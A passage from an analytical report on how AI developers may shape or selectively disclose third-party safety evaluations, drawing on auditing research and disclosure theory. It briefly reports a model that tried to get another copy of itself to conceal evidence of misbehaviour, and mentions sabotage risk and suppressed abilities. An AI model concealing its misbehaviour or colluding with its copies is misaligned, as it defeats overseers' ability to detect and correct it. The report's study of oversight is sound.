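Some outside evaluators have made firmer commitments. SecureBio helped write a standard called AEF-1 with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and applies it to every model assessment. The most neglected details can fit in a few sentences. SecureBio opens its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by stating that it tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9, 2026, that OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content, and that the model beat every human expert score on one group of tests. Most of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined had nothing about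 access.

Developers have endorsed some of the same practices through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends printing one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed, and describing the methods in full if the benchmark is public. None of these companies' three reports from spring 2025 included an example question from a biology or chemistry benchmark.

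OpenAI's more recent system cards include some details that STREAM recommends, such as question formats and the sample size of a new biology test. It's unclear whether STREAM contributed to this, and the improvement is uneven, since OpenAI didn't report the sample size for its hallucination test.

*Evaluation Cards* argues that earlier standards failed to catch on partly because filling in forms is tedious and repeats work that developers have already done for their system cards. It proposes using software to collect the details automatically. This would save developers time, but software can collect only what has been published, so it can't help when a developer would rather keep a detail private. Medical journals can refuse to print an incomplete trial report, although they often don't. A developer publishes its own system card, so no one else can insist on a particular detail unless a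 law or contract requires it.

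## Why would a developer shape what an audit report says?

Developers write their own system cards, and they have several ways to influence what outside auditors write. Staufer and colleagues argue that companies in AI and other fields have "strong incentives to game audits" and to influence how the results are reported. The three earlier works they cite, on corporate compliance, financial auditing and environmental disclosure, only partly support this claim. Later research on accountants and an experiment with pollution auditors in India support it better.

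### What a favorable report is worth

A favorable report helps a developer sell to customers who can't test the product themselves. An employer buying hiring software may lack the staff and data to check the algorithms, so a mention of independent auditors helps persuade it. Investors also have trouble checking the product, and a favorable report makes the company look less likely to face an expensive lawsuit.

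A report can also affect when a developer releases a model. OpenAI's safety policy sets ability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it didn't believe the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The opposite finding could have been costly. If a new model would earn $20 million a week and an unfavorable report led to four more weeks of testing, the developer would forgo $80 million in sales, probably far more than the tests cost.

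A favorable report may reduce the developer's legal risk. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer can present the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care.

### How a developer can influence a report

A developer that wants a favorable report has many options short of asking an auditor to lie.

| What the developer controls | How it could use this |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Hire one with a reputation for leniency, or replace one that is too strict |
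| Access | Withhold the model version or documents most likely to reveal a problem |
| Scope | Leave the most worrying skill or product out of the contract |
| Deadline | Allow too little time for good elicitation or a second round of tests |
| Payment | Let the auditor understand that future work depends on a satisfied client |
| Confidentiality | Prevent the auditor from telling anyone about an unfavorable result |
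| Review of drafts | Ask for deletions or softer wording |

A developer can get a favorable report by choosing among auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of judging a borderline model acceptable. A developer that consulted all five privately would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of receiving at least one favorable report, which it could publish while withholding any unfavorable ones.

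Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company expects its current auditor to criticize its accounts and looks for another that will approve them.

### Compliance programs

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examined the codes of conduct and other internal programs that companies adopt to keep their staff within the law. American law rewards companies for having these programs. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a convicted company could get a lighter sentence if its program was "effective", and a program could still count as effective even though it had failed to prevent the crime.

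Krawiec found little evidence that corporate compliance programs reduce misconduct. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and courts have trouble telling afterward whether it was real. So a company that profits from breaking the law can adopt a convincing program, carry on as before and face lighter penalties. Its managers may also allow this because they can benefit from the misconduct while bearing few of the losses.

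Krawiec thought most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. But even their companies have to buy elaborate programs, because the law treats companies without them harshly.

Krawiec's argument supports part of what Staufer and colleagues claim. When courts and customers reward the appearance of good conduct and can't easily check the conduct itself, companies have a reason to invest in the appearance. An AI developer could use an audit to create that appearance. But Krawiec's argument is about companies' internal programs, so it isn't evidence that companies influence outside auditors or their reports.

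### Financial auditors

*Does Opinion Shopping Impair Auditor Independence and Audit Quality?* (Lu, 2006) is closer to the subject but gives the claim less support. Lu analyzed what happens when companies threaten to dismiss their auditors and shop for new ones. Neither the old auditor nor the new one lost its independence, and the new one did a higher-quality audit. Investors and the new auditor also reacted to the switch in ways that reduced the company's gain. The paper suggests that companies have a motive to shop for opinions, but that the market limits how well this works.

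Investors can react to a change of auditor only if they know about it. American public companies have to announce such a change, but readers of an AI system card usually can't tell whether the developer dropped an evaluator.

Later studies found that opinion shopping often succeeds. Researchers can't see what opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose, so they estimate it with a statistical method that Clive Lennox published in 2000. Newton, Persellin and colleagues used this method in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. They found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures that guard against errors and fraud in their accounts, mostly where audit firms competed hard for clients.

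*Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* used the same method to study companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company can stay in business is supposed to warn investors in a "going concern" opinion. Distressed companies succeeded in avoiding these warnings, and those that switched auditors to avoid them were more likely to get a clean opinion and then fail. The sample included more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, according to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the rules on auditors' independence in 2002.

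These results depend on how well the method estimates opinions that nobody gave. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* makes a more direct comparison. It found that when companies got a better opinion after changing the partner in charge of their audit, the new partners had previously given clean opinions more often than the partners they replaced.

Staufer and colleagues' claim about financial auditing is well supported, though Lu's paper is a poor source for it. The finding about competitive markets suggests that opinion shopping could become easier if many firms begin to compete for AI audit contracts.

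### Environmental disclosure

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 to see whether they disclosed their most harmful pollution or only the milder kinds.

In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel explain the measure with the example of a railroad that produces 27 pollutants. The company looks open because it discloses figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage. The difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, is its score for selective disclosure. A positive score means the company disclosed mostly its less harmful pollutants, and a negative score means it disclosed mostly the worst ones.

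The study found that the worst polluters were less selective in what they reported, even though they have the most to hide. In the draft, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse than another's scored about 0.1 lower on selectivity, nearly half a standard deviation. This tendency was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and better protection of civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that heavy polluters attract critics, who might catch them hiding something.

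The average scores in the draft were also negative, at about −0.05 for companies listed only at home and −0.11 for those with a foreign stock listing, which means that disclosures on average covered a larger share of the damage than of the pollutants. But a company can get a low score while disclosing little. A cement maker that discloses only its greenhouse gas emissions scores low because those gases do most of the damage, while a company that discloses nothing scores zero.

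The damage figures are estimates too, calculated from each company's revenue and the typical pollution in its industries. The researchers didn't assign companies to more or less scrutiny, so something else about heavy polluters could explain their disclosures.

The study shows that some companies disclose selectively, but its main finding is that outside scrutiny may restrain them. This suggests that a famous AI developer, with journalists and researchers checking every release, might report less selectively than an obscure one, even if its models are more dangerous.

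### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Unlike these studies, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing auditors' incentives. The researchers ran the experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants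 paid about 24,000 on average, and at that price auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
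| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers compared the engineers' measurements with the auditors' and found that 29% of the audit readings in this group falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

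Under the new system, false readings of this kind were 80% less common, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

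Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had reasons to expect the changes to work best in combination. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

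Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimated that taking readings cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing them, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher. An average auditor who switched to taking readings would therefore have earned slightly less.

The experiment is strong evidence that what auditors report depends on who chooses, pays and checks them. However, it measured false readings, and much of what it found would be called fabrication in an AI audit rather than selective or obscure reporting. Auditors who will invent a number would presumably also leave one out, since that is easier and safer, but the experiment didn't test this. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Checking an AI evaluation the same way would require a second evaluator with access to the same version of the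 model, perhaps before its release.

### The terms on which AI evaluators work

There has been no experiment like this one on AI audits, so the best evidence of developers' influence comes from evaluators' descriptions of their work. METR has published unusually detailed ones.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so developers have little financial influence over it. It runs on donations and turns down money from employees of leading AI companies. But developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so METR didn't need permission to test them. A developer that keeps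 its weights private can decide whether METR sees its next model before release.

Developers also supply information that METR can't check. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on assurances from the company, including that OpenAI hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and noted that it hadn't verified them. It didn't assess the risk that AI models might sabotage work inside the companies that build them, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

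OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that report before METR could publish it, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an earlier model, GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said METR had cut details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI from the published report. Sato said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

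The published reports support this account to some extent. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes much that OpenAI's communications staff might have preferred to leave out, such as incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, in which a staff member found several new vulnerabilities. Two months later, METR criticized part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic still gave METR access to the models it launched later that year.

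But this evidence comes only from evaluations that ended in a published report. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with and when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to the model by a code name. These precautions are reasonable for an unreleased product, but they also mean that outsiders might never learn an evaluation had begun if the developer called it off after a bad early result. No public evidence shows this has happened to METR.

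METR used to work under weaker terms. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR objected to people calling its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. A developer could have gained the prestige of an outside audit from this work while outsiders had no way to learn what METR found.

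Developers also decide how much of an evaluator's work to include in their own system cards. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies about outside testing, OpenAI named the American and British safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings are relevant.

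Much less is known about evaluators that do accept payment, because published reports rarely describe how developers selected or paid them.

Paid audits may soon become more common. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord behind the deadline is not binding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the companies choose and pay these auditors themselves, they will have the same arrangement that Gujarat's plants had under the old system.

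### Reasons to report honestly

A developer that leaves out a bad result risks getting caught. If the omission would bring in $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, leaving the result out is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. Critics who raise that chance can make reporting the result the better business decision, which fits what Marquis and colleagues found about heavy polluters.

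Outsiders do sometimes expose misleading reports. Engler publicly accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit, and reporters traced OpenAI's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 to the harness. But fear for its reputation should discourage a developer from obscure reporting more than from selective reporting, because selective reporting is harder for outsiders to detect.

Staff can reveal what outsiders can't see, as Yann LeCun did with Meta's Llama 4 results. If hundreds of employees know about an unfavorable result, the developer has to consider that one of them may disclose it.

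A developer that publishes a half-truth may have to answer to regulators or investors. But a candid report creates a record of what the developer knew, which someone could use against it in court if the model later causes harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish less.

Developers also have reasons to want tough audits. OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", and a company that wrongly believes its model is safe could face a disaster. But a developer can get most of the benefit of accurate findings from a private report.

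### Haste and other innocent causes

Many omissions probably have nothing to do with these incentives. Developers often publish a system card on the day they launch a model, and its authors may run out of time or space. They may also leave out a detail because they think readers don't need it, or because it would help someone misuse the model.

Some omissions even make the developer look worse. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention that METR had seen the model's raw reasoning. Mentioning this would have made the evaluation sound more thorough, so a desire to impress readers doesn't explain the omission.

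One way to tell whether developers omit results out of haste or to protect a product is to compare what they leave out with what they publish. Developers in a hurry should omit good and bad results at about the same rate, while those protecting a product should omit more of the bad ones. Turner and colleagues could make this comparison for antidepressants because the FDA had all the results. No outsider has a complete set for AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers the closest substitute, a comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks. It found no significant sign of bias, but it could have missed a good deal of it.

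Even a rushed evaluation can be partly the developer's choice, because the developer usually sets both the launch date and the evaluator's deadline. METR had ten business days for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. If a developer knows that a thorough evaluation takes a month but allows only two weeks, it has accepted a less informative report, whether or not it hoped for a favorable one.

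## Why do readers not treat silence as bad news?

If readers assumed the worst about every result missing from a report, a developer would gain nothing by leaving out a bad one. In 1981, two economists showed why rational readers should assume the worst, and why almost everyone would then publish. This process, called unraveling, works only under certain conditions, which AI evaluations often don't meet.

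### The unraveling argument

Suppose many developers have each tested a model and given it a safety score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible, and can either publish its true score or stay silent.

If nobody published, readers would assume every model scored the average, 50. Any developer whose model scored above 50 would then do better by publishing. Once those developers had published, the remaining models would all score between 0 and 50, so readers would assume they scored 25. Developers whose models scored above 25 would then do better by publishing, and the average among the silent developers' models would fall again.

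| Step | Scores of the silent developers | Readers' estimate of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | Those above 0.8 |

In the end, only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. A developer that can follow this argument will publish straight away, so the steps don't have to happen one after another.

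Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the idea with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". A buyer who sees "at least six" should assume the box holds exactly six. By the same logic, readers of the press statement in the invented case, who were told only that the model "scored below undergraduates", should have assumed a score just under the undergraduates' 60%.

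Grossman shows that a seller can't mislead customers by staying silent, even in a deliberately hard case where the seller has no competitors, the product is new, and the customers will never buy from the seller again.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about a product but can't misreport it. A developer with a set of test results is in a similar position. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavorable data, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This result requires that communication is free and that the buyer can detect when something is missing.

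The full argument holds only if publishing costs nothing and readers can trust what developers publish, know that the results exist, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

### When readers can't check the claims

Grossman's seller can prove the number of apples or the weight of a diamond, since anyone can check them. But a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world hasn't proved anything, because a bad doctor could make the same claim.

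Many claims about AI models are hard for readers to check. Chaudhury judged only about 13 of 61 published claims directly verifiable. If readers can't tell an honest 95% score from an exaggerated one, they will discount both. A developer with a good result then gains less by publishing it, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result.

### When the results may not exist

In a 1985 paper, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when readers aren't sure that a company has anything to disclose. A company with no information can't easily prove that it has none, so a company with bad news can pretend to have no information either.

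A simple version of this model shows how much a developer can hide. In it, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With probability q, the developer has no result, perhaps because it never ran the test. Otherwise it knows its score and can publish it or stay silent.

Let t be the score that readers assign to a silent developer. A developer with a result publishes if its score is above t and stays silent if it is below, so t is also the cut-off. Silent developers therefore come in two kinds:

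- Those with no result make up a share q of all developers, and their average score is 1/2.
- Those hiding a result make up a share (1 − q)t, and their average score is t/2.

Rational readers set t equal to the average score of the whole silent group:

t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

Its positive solution is t = (√q − q)/(1 − q). The top of this fraction is √q(1 − √q) and the bottom is (1 − √q)(1 + √q), so it simplifies to:

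t = √q/(1 + √q)

If there is a 25% chance that the developer has no result, √q is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Every developer with a score below a third stays silent.

| Chance that the developer has no result | Cut-off | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None are silent, except at a score of 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
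| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 10% |

A little doubt goes a long way. If only 1% of developers have no result, about 9% of those with one can hide it.

The readers in this model reason correctly. They know that some silent developers are hiding a result, and their estimate is right on average, but they can't tell which developers are hiding one. At q = 25%, the developers hiding a result have an average score of one sixth, and readers put them at one third. The developers with no result to hide average one half, but readers also put them at one third because the others stay silent.

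### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) deals with a different obstacle. Readers know that the company has information, but publishing it would harm the company, for instance because competitors could use it. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or news that isn't good enough to outweigh the harm.

We can calculate the effect if scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing is as bad for a developer as losing c points. If every developer scoring below a cut-off t stays silent, readers estimate a silent developer's score at t/2, the average for that group. A developer exactly at the cut-off gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and the two must be equal, so t = 2c. When c is 10, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent, and when c is 50 or more, nobody publishes.

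Adding a number to a system card takes an AI developer little effort, but the consequences can be expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that reporting risks could increase a company's liability and the likelihood of lawsuits, while reporting capabilities helps it sell. Unlike the fixed cost in the calculation, the legal cost is highest for the worst results, which gives companies even more reason to hide them.

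Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models another drawback of disclosure. An AI lab that finds verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous ability can warn the public, so that others can protect themselves, or keep quiet. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced models, so a warning also gives a rival reason to think the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often.

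In an example with invented numbers that fit Ding's conditions, a lab gains 7 from giving a warning and loses between 0 and 20 preparing it, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2. 60% of labs with evidence of danger are advanced, and the rival benefits from speeding up only if the lab that gave the warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced.

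In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced lab expects to lose 3 this way, so it warns only if the cost is below 4, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced lab expects to lose 1 and warns 30% of the time. Overall, 76% of the dangerous findings stay secret, even though everyone is rational and every warning is true.

Silence is slightly good news here, because labs that have found no danger have nothing to warn about and stay silent too. If 20% of labs have evidence of danger, a reader who hears nothing from a lab should lower the probability that it has such evidence to 16%. Rewarding labs for warnings would produce more warnings, but Ding finds that it can also make a rival more likely to speed up after each one.

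The evidence for this theory is thin. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### How people interpret silence in experiments

Even if the other conditions hold, readers still have to work out what silence means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender knew a secret number and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

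Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about the withheld numbers, and senders, on average, accurately predicted how receivers would react. So withholding bad news was mostly a sensible response to how receivers behaved.

Receivers did learn when they saw the secret number a few seconds after each round, and play then moved towards full disclosure. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, and an official who relied on a selective report may never find out what it omitted.

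The same researchers then tested obscure reporting. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes an experiment in which senders had to report a secret number between 1 and 10 truthfully but could make the report hard to read. The sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from one to 20, and a computer generated numbers that added up to the secret one. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver a plain "3" or a table of 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

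In the main sessions, 294 participants each played 30 rounds, switching between the two roles at random and learning the true number after every round. Unraveling should happen here too, because if receivers assumed that a long report hid a 1, everyone with a higher number would keep the report short.

More than 72% of senders used at least 15 numbers in their reports when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72% used five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Receivers guessed too high by 1.18 on average when the secret number was 1, and by 0.94 when it was 2. They improved with practice, but in the second half of the game they still guessed too high and senders still wrote long reports.

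The receivers knew what the senders were doing. After the game, participants estimated that the values hidden in reports of 16 to 20 numbers averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so they were too suspicious. Yet during the game, with the tables in front of them, they had guessed too high, at 4.2 on average.

Receivers may have trusted their own arithmetic too much. Someone who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 6 should guess lower than 6, because the sum may be wrong and long reports usually hide low numbers. In a separate test with four such sums, 34% of the 160 participants got all four right, but 42% thought they had. The 2018 version of the paper attributes the high guesses to this overconfidence. The version published in 2022 is more cautious and allows that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders used long reports.

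The gap between the participants' suspicion afterwards and their guesses during the game is relevant to long system cards. An official may know that developers can bury bad results, yet read 200 pages, find nothing alarming and feel reassured. However, the participants were all 25 or younger, and adding numbers under time pressure is very different from reading a safety report.

Readers can't treat complexity as a reliable bad sign either. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) argue in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers sometimes use complex reports to hide information and sometimes to convey more of it. A developer that publishes every run, setting and margin of error will also produce a long report.

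*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment which found that people can use incomplete information about AI products quite well. Participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Those who saw only each system's accuracy, and not the quality of its data, still avoided most of the bad ones. But the researchers decided what to reveal, so participants had no reason to ask what a developer was hiding.

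### When an AI developer omits a test

More of the four conditions hold for some tests than for others. A popular benchmark missing from a launch announcement comes much closer to meeting them all than a private safety test missing from a system card.

| Condition | Popular benchmark | Private safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free | Nearly, apart from the embarrassment of a low score | Often not, because of lawsuits, rivals or dangerous details |
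| Readers can check the result | Usually, once the model is public | Rarely, because they lack the questions or the tested version |
| Readers know the result exists | They can make a good guess | Usually not |
| Readers draw the right conclusion | Some experts do | They don't know there is a conclusion to draw |

Anthropic had recently used all ten standard benchmarks, so Chan noticed when OpenAI left out four of them in announcing GPT-4o. In the invented case, the official had no such list for comparison. Two of the conditions held, since the developer could have added the 71% in one line and the evaluator could have confirmed it. But the official had no indication that a run with web search had taken place.

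Readers in Dye's model are unsure whether a result exists, but they know the chance that it does. A reader who has never thought of a test is worse off, because they don't assign it any chance at all. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers often have the resources to build private benchmarks that never become public, though their model covers the reverse problem, in which an evaluator keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train for them. METR's strictest secrecy rules can also keep the public from learning that an evaluation has begun.

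One remedy is to announce that an evaluation took place even when its findings stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses this option for outside reviews of AI developers, but objects that the public would learn nothing about what the reviewers found. Under the unraveling argument, the public could learn something, because readers have a reason to be suspicious when a developer is free to publish the findings and doesn't. They have no such reason if a blanket rule keeps all findings private, whether good or bad.

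### Can experts or competitors do the discounting?

One reply is that most readers don't have to be skeptical themselves, because experts can discount a suspicious report and everyone else can follow their lead, or a competitor can point out what is missing.

Experts do help, but the trusting readers still matter. Suppose a developer cares about its readers' average opinion, and a share n of them always put a silent model at 50. The rest are experts who know that a result exists and discount silence correctly. If everyone below t is silent, the experts' estimate is t/2, so the cut-off satisfies:

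t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2

This gives t = 100n/(1 + n). When all readers are trusting, every developer scoring below 50 stays silent. The cut-off falls to 33 when half the readers are experts and to 9 when 90% are. Experts can bring about full disclosure only when they are the only readers the developer needs to convince, such as a regulator's technical staff with the power to delay a release.

Experts may also decide that careful reading isn't worth the effort. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players do well by matching one another. Players who could understand a complicated disclosure were less likely to analyze it, especially when they believed others wouldn't understand it. An investor who expects the market to react to a new model's headline score has a similar reason to skip the system card.

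Experts also can't correct for results they know nothing about. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested how missing scores affect a method for ranking AI models. When only about a quarter of the known scores were kept, chosen at random, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their rank in the full data. When high scores were much more likely to be kept, the average was 5.0 places. An expert who knew how strongly developers favor high scores could partly correct the ranking, but the researchers could vary that preference only because they already had all the scores, and they can't identify the results that real developers never reported.

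Competitors are better placed than most experts to investigate a missing result, because they have the staff and computers to run a rival's public model on the test the rival left out. A competitor that did well on the same test can also publish its result, which makes the rival's silence conspicuous. But competitors can't easily test an unreleased version of the model or one with its safeguards off.

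Competition can also make reporting worse. Jin and colleagues describe a 2006 model by the economist Ran Spiegler in which customers can evaluate only one of a product's many features. Companies respond by making some features attractive and others poor, and more competition can lead to more of this. AI developers have the same opportunity when readers compare models by one or two headline benchmarks.

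So far, competition hasn't pushed most developers into reporting their safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. If customers assumed the other nine had the worst possible results, those companies would be under heavy pressure to publish. Some of them may have had no results to publish, and outsiders can't tell which.

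The best example of a competitor alerting readers to missing results is the study of private testing on Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the rival developer Cohere. Readers can now be skeptical about the missing results, but they still don't know the scores.

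## What does transparency theory say about disclosure that misleads?

The unraveling argument depends on readers being able to understand and use whatever a developer publishes. Scholars of communication, politics and accounting have long doubted that they can, even when the publisher is honest. Staufer and colleagues draw on one of these critiques, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), to argue that selective or obscure reporting can make a rigorous evaluation misleading.

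### The ideal of looking inside

Ananny and Crawford criticize the belief, behind many calls to open up algorithms, that people who can see how a system works will understand it and so be able to govern it. On this view, every extra fact brings an observer closer to the truth. The belief dates back at least to the 1790s, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave".

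The article lists ten limitations of this ideal. Seven appear below, each with an example of how it might affect an AI audit report.

| Limitation | Ananny and Crawford's reasoning | Example from an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Openness can do harm | It can expose vulnerable people, and companies say it lets others game their systems | A full set of questions about pathogens could help an attacker |
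| It can look like all or nothing | Edward Snowden gave secret files to chosen journalists instead of publishing everything | A government could see test logs that the public can't |
| It burdens individuals | People have to find, interpret and compare the information themselves | A small business has to compare system cards that describe different tests |
| It may not build trust | Few studies confirm that it does | A developer that admits failures may look worse than a silent rival |
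| Professionals guard their expertise | Openness would reveal how much of their work relies on unwritten judgment | Graders may not explain how they settled borderline answers |
| Some systems defy explanation | Engineers can build a system that works without knowing why it does | Testers with full access may be unable to say why a model failed |
| Systems change | Code and data show a system only as it was at one moment | A report on June's version may not describe September's |

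The remaining three limitations matter more here, because they explain how an accurate report can mislead its readers or achieve nothing.

Disclosure can hide information. Ananny and Crawford draw this point from Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi's *Managing Opacity* (2016), which distinguishes visibility from transparency. An organization can make a fact visible without making it easy to find. Sometimes important details get lost by accident in a mass of others. But an organization that has to disclose something may deliberately release a lot of trivial material to distract readers from what it would rather conceal. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organization that has to share its records and prints them on hundreds of reams of paper, which someone then has to search by hand.

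If this is right, the length of a system card is a poor measure of its openness, and requiring more detail could make a damaging result harder to find. In the experiments on complex disclosure, senders with low numbers chose long reports, so deliberate overload occurs at least in the laboratory.

People can also see a system without understanding it. When image-recognition software from Google and other companies failed on people with dark skin, the engineers had complete access to its design but couldn't say exactly where the fault was. Ananny and Crawford compare this with research on how children learn, which suggests that people understand a complex system by experimenting with it, not just by looking at its parts. In the invented case, an official who received all 100 of the model's answers might still not know whether the model could rescue a failed experiment. The official might learn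 more by spending half an hour asking it follow-up questions with a biologist's help.

Finally, disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. Publicity works by shaming people, but some organizations carry on despite the shame. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have survived a lot of criticism. If misconduct continues after it is exposed, people may become more cynical. If the invented developer had printed the 71% but the official had no authority to delay the release, the model would still have come out on the same day.

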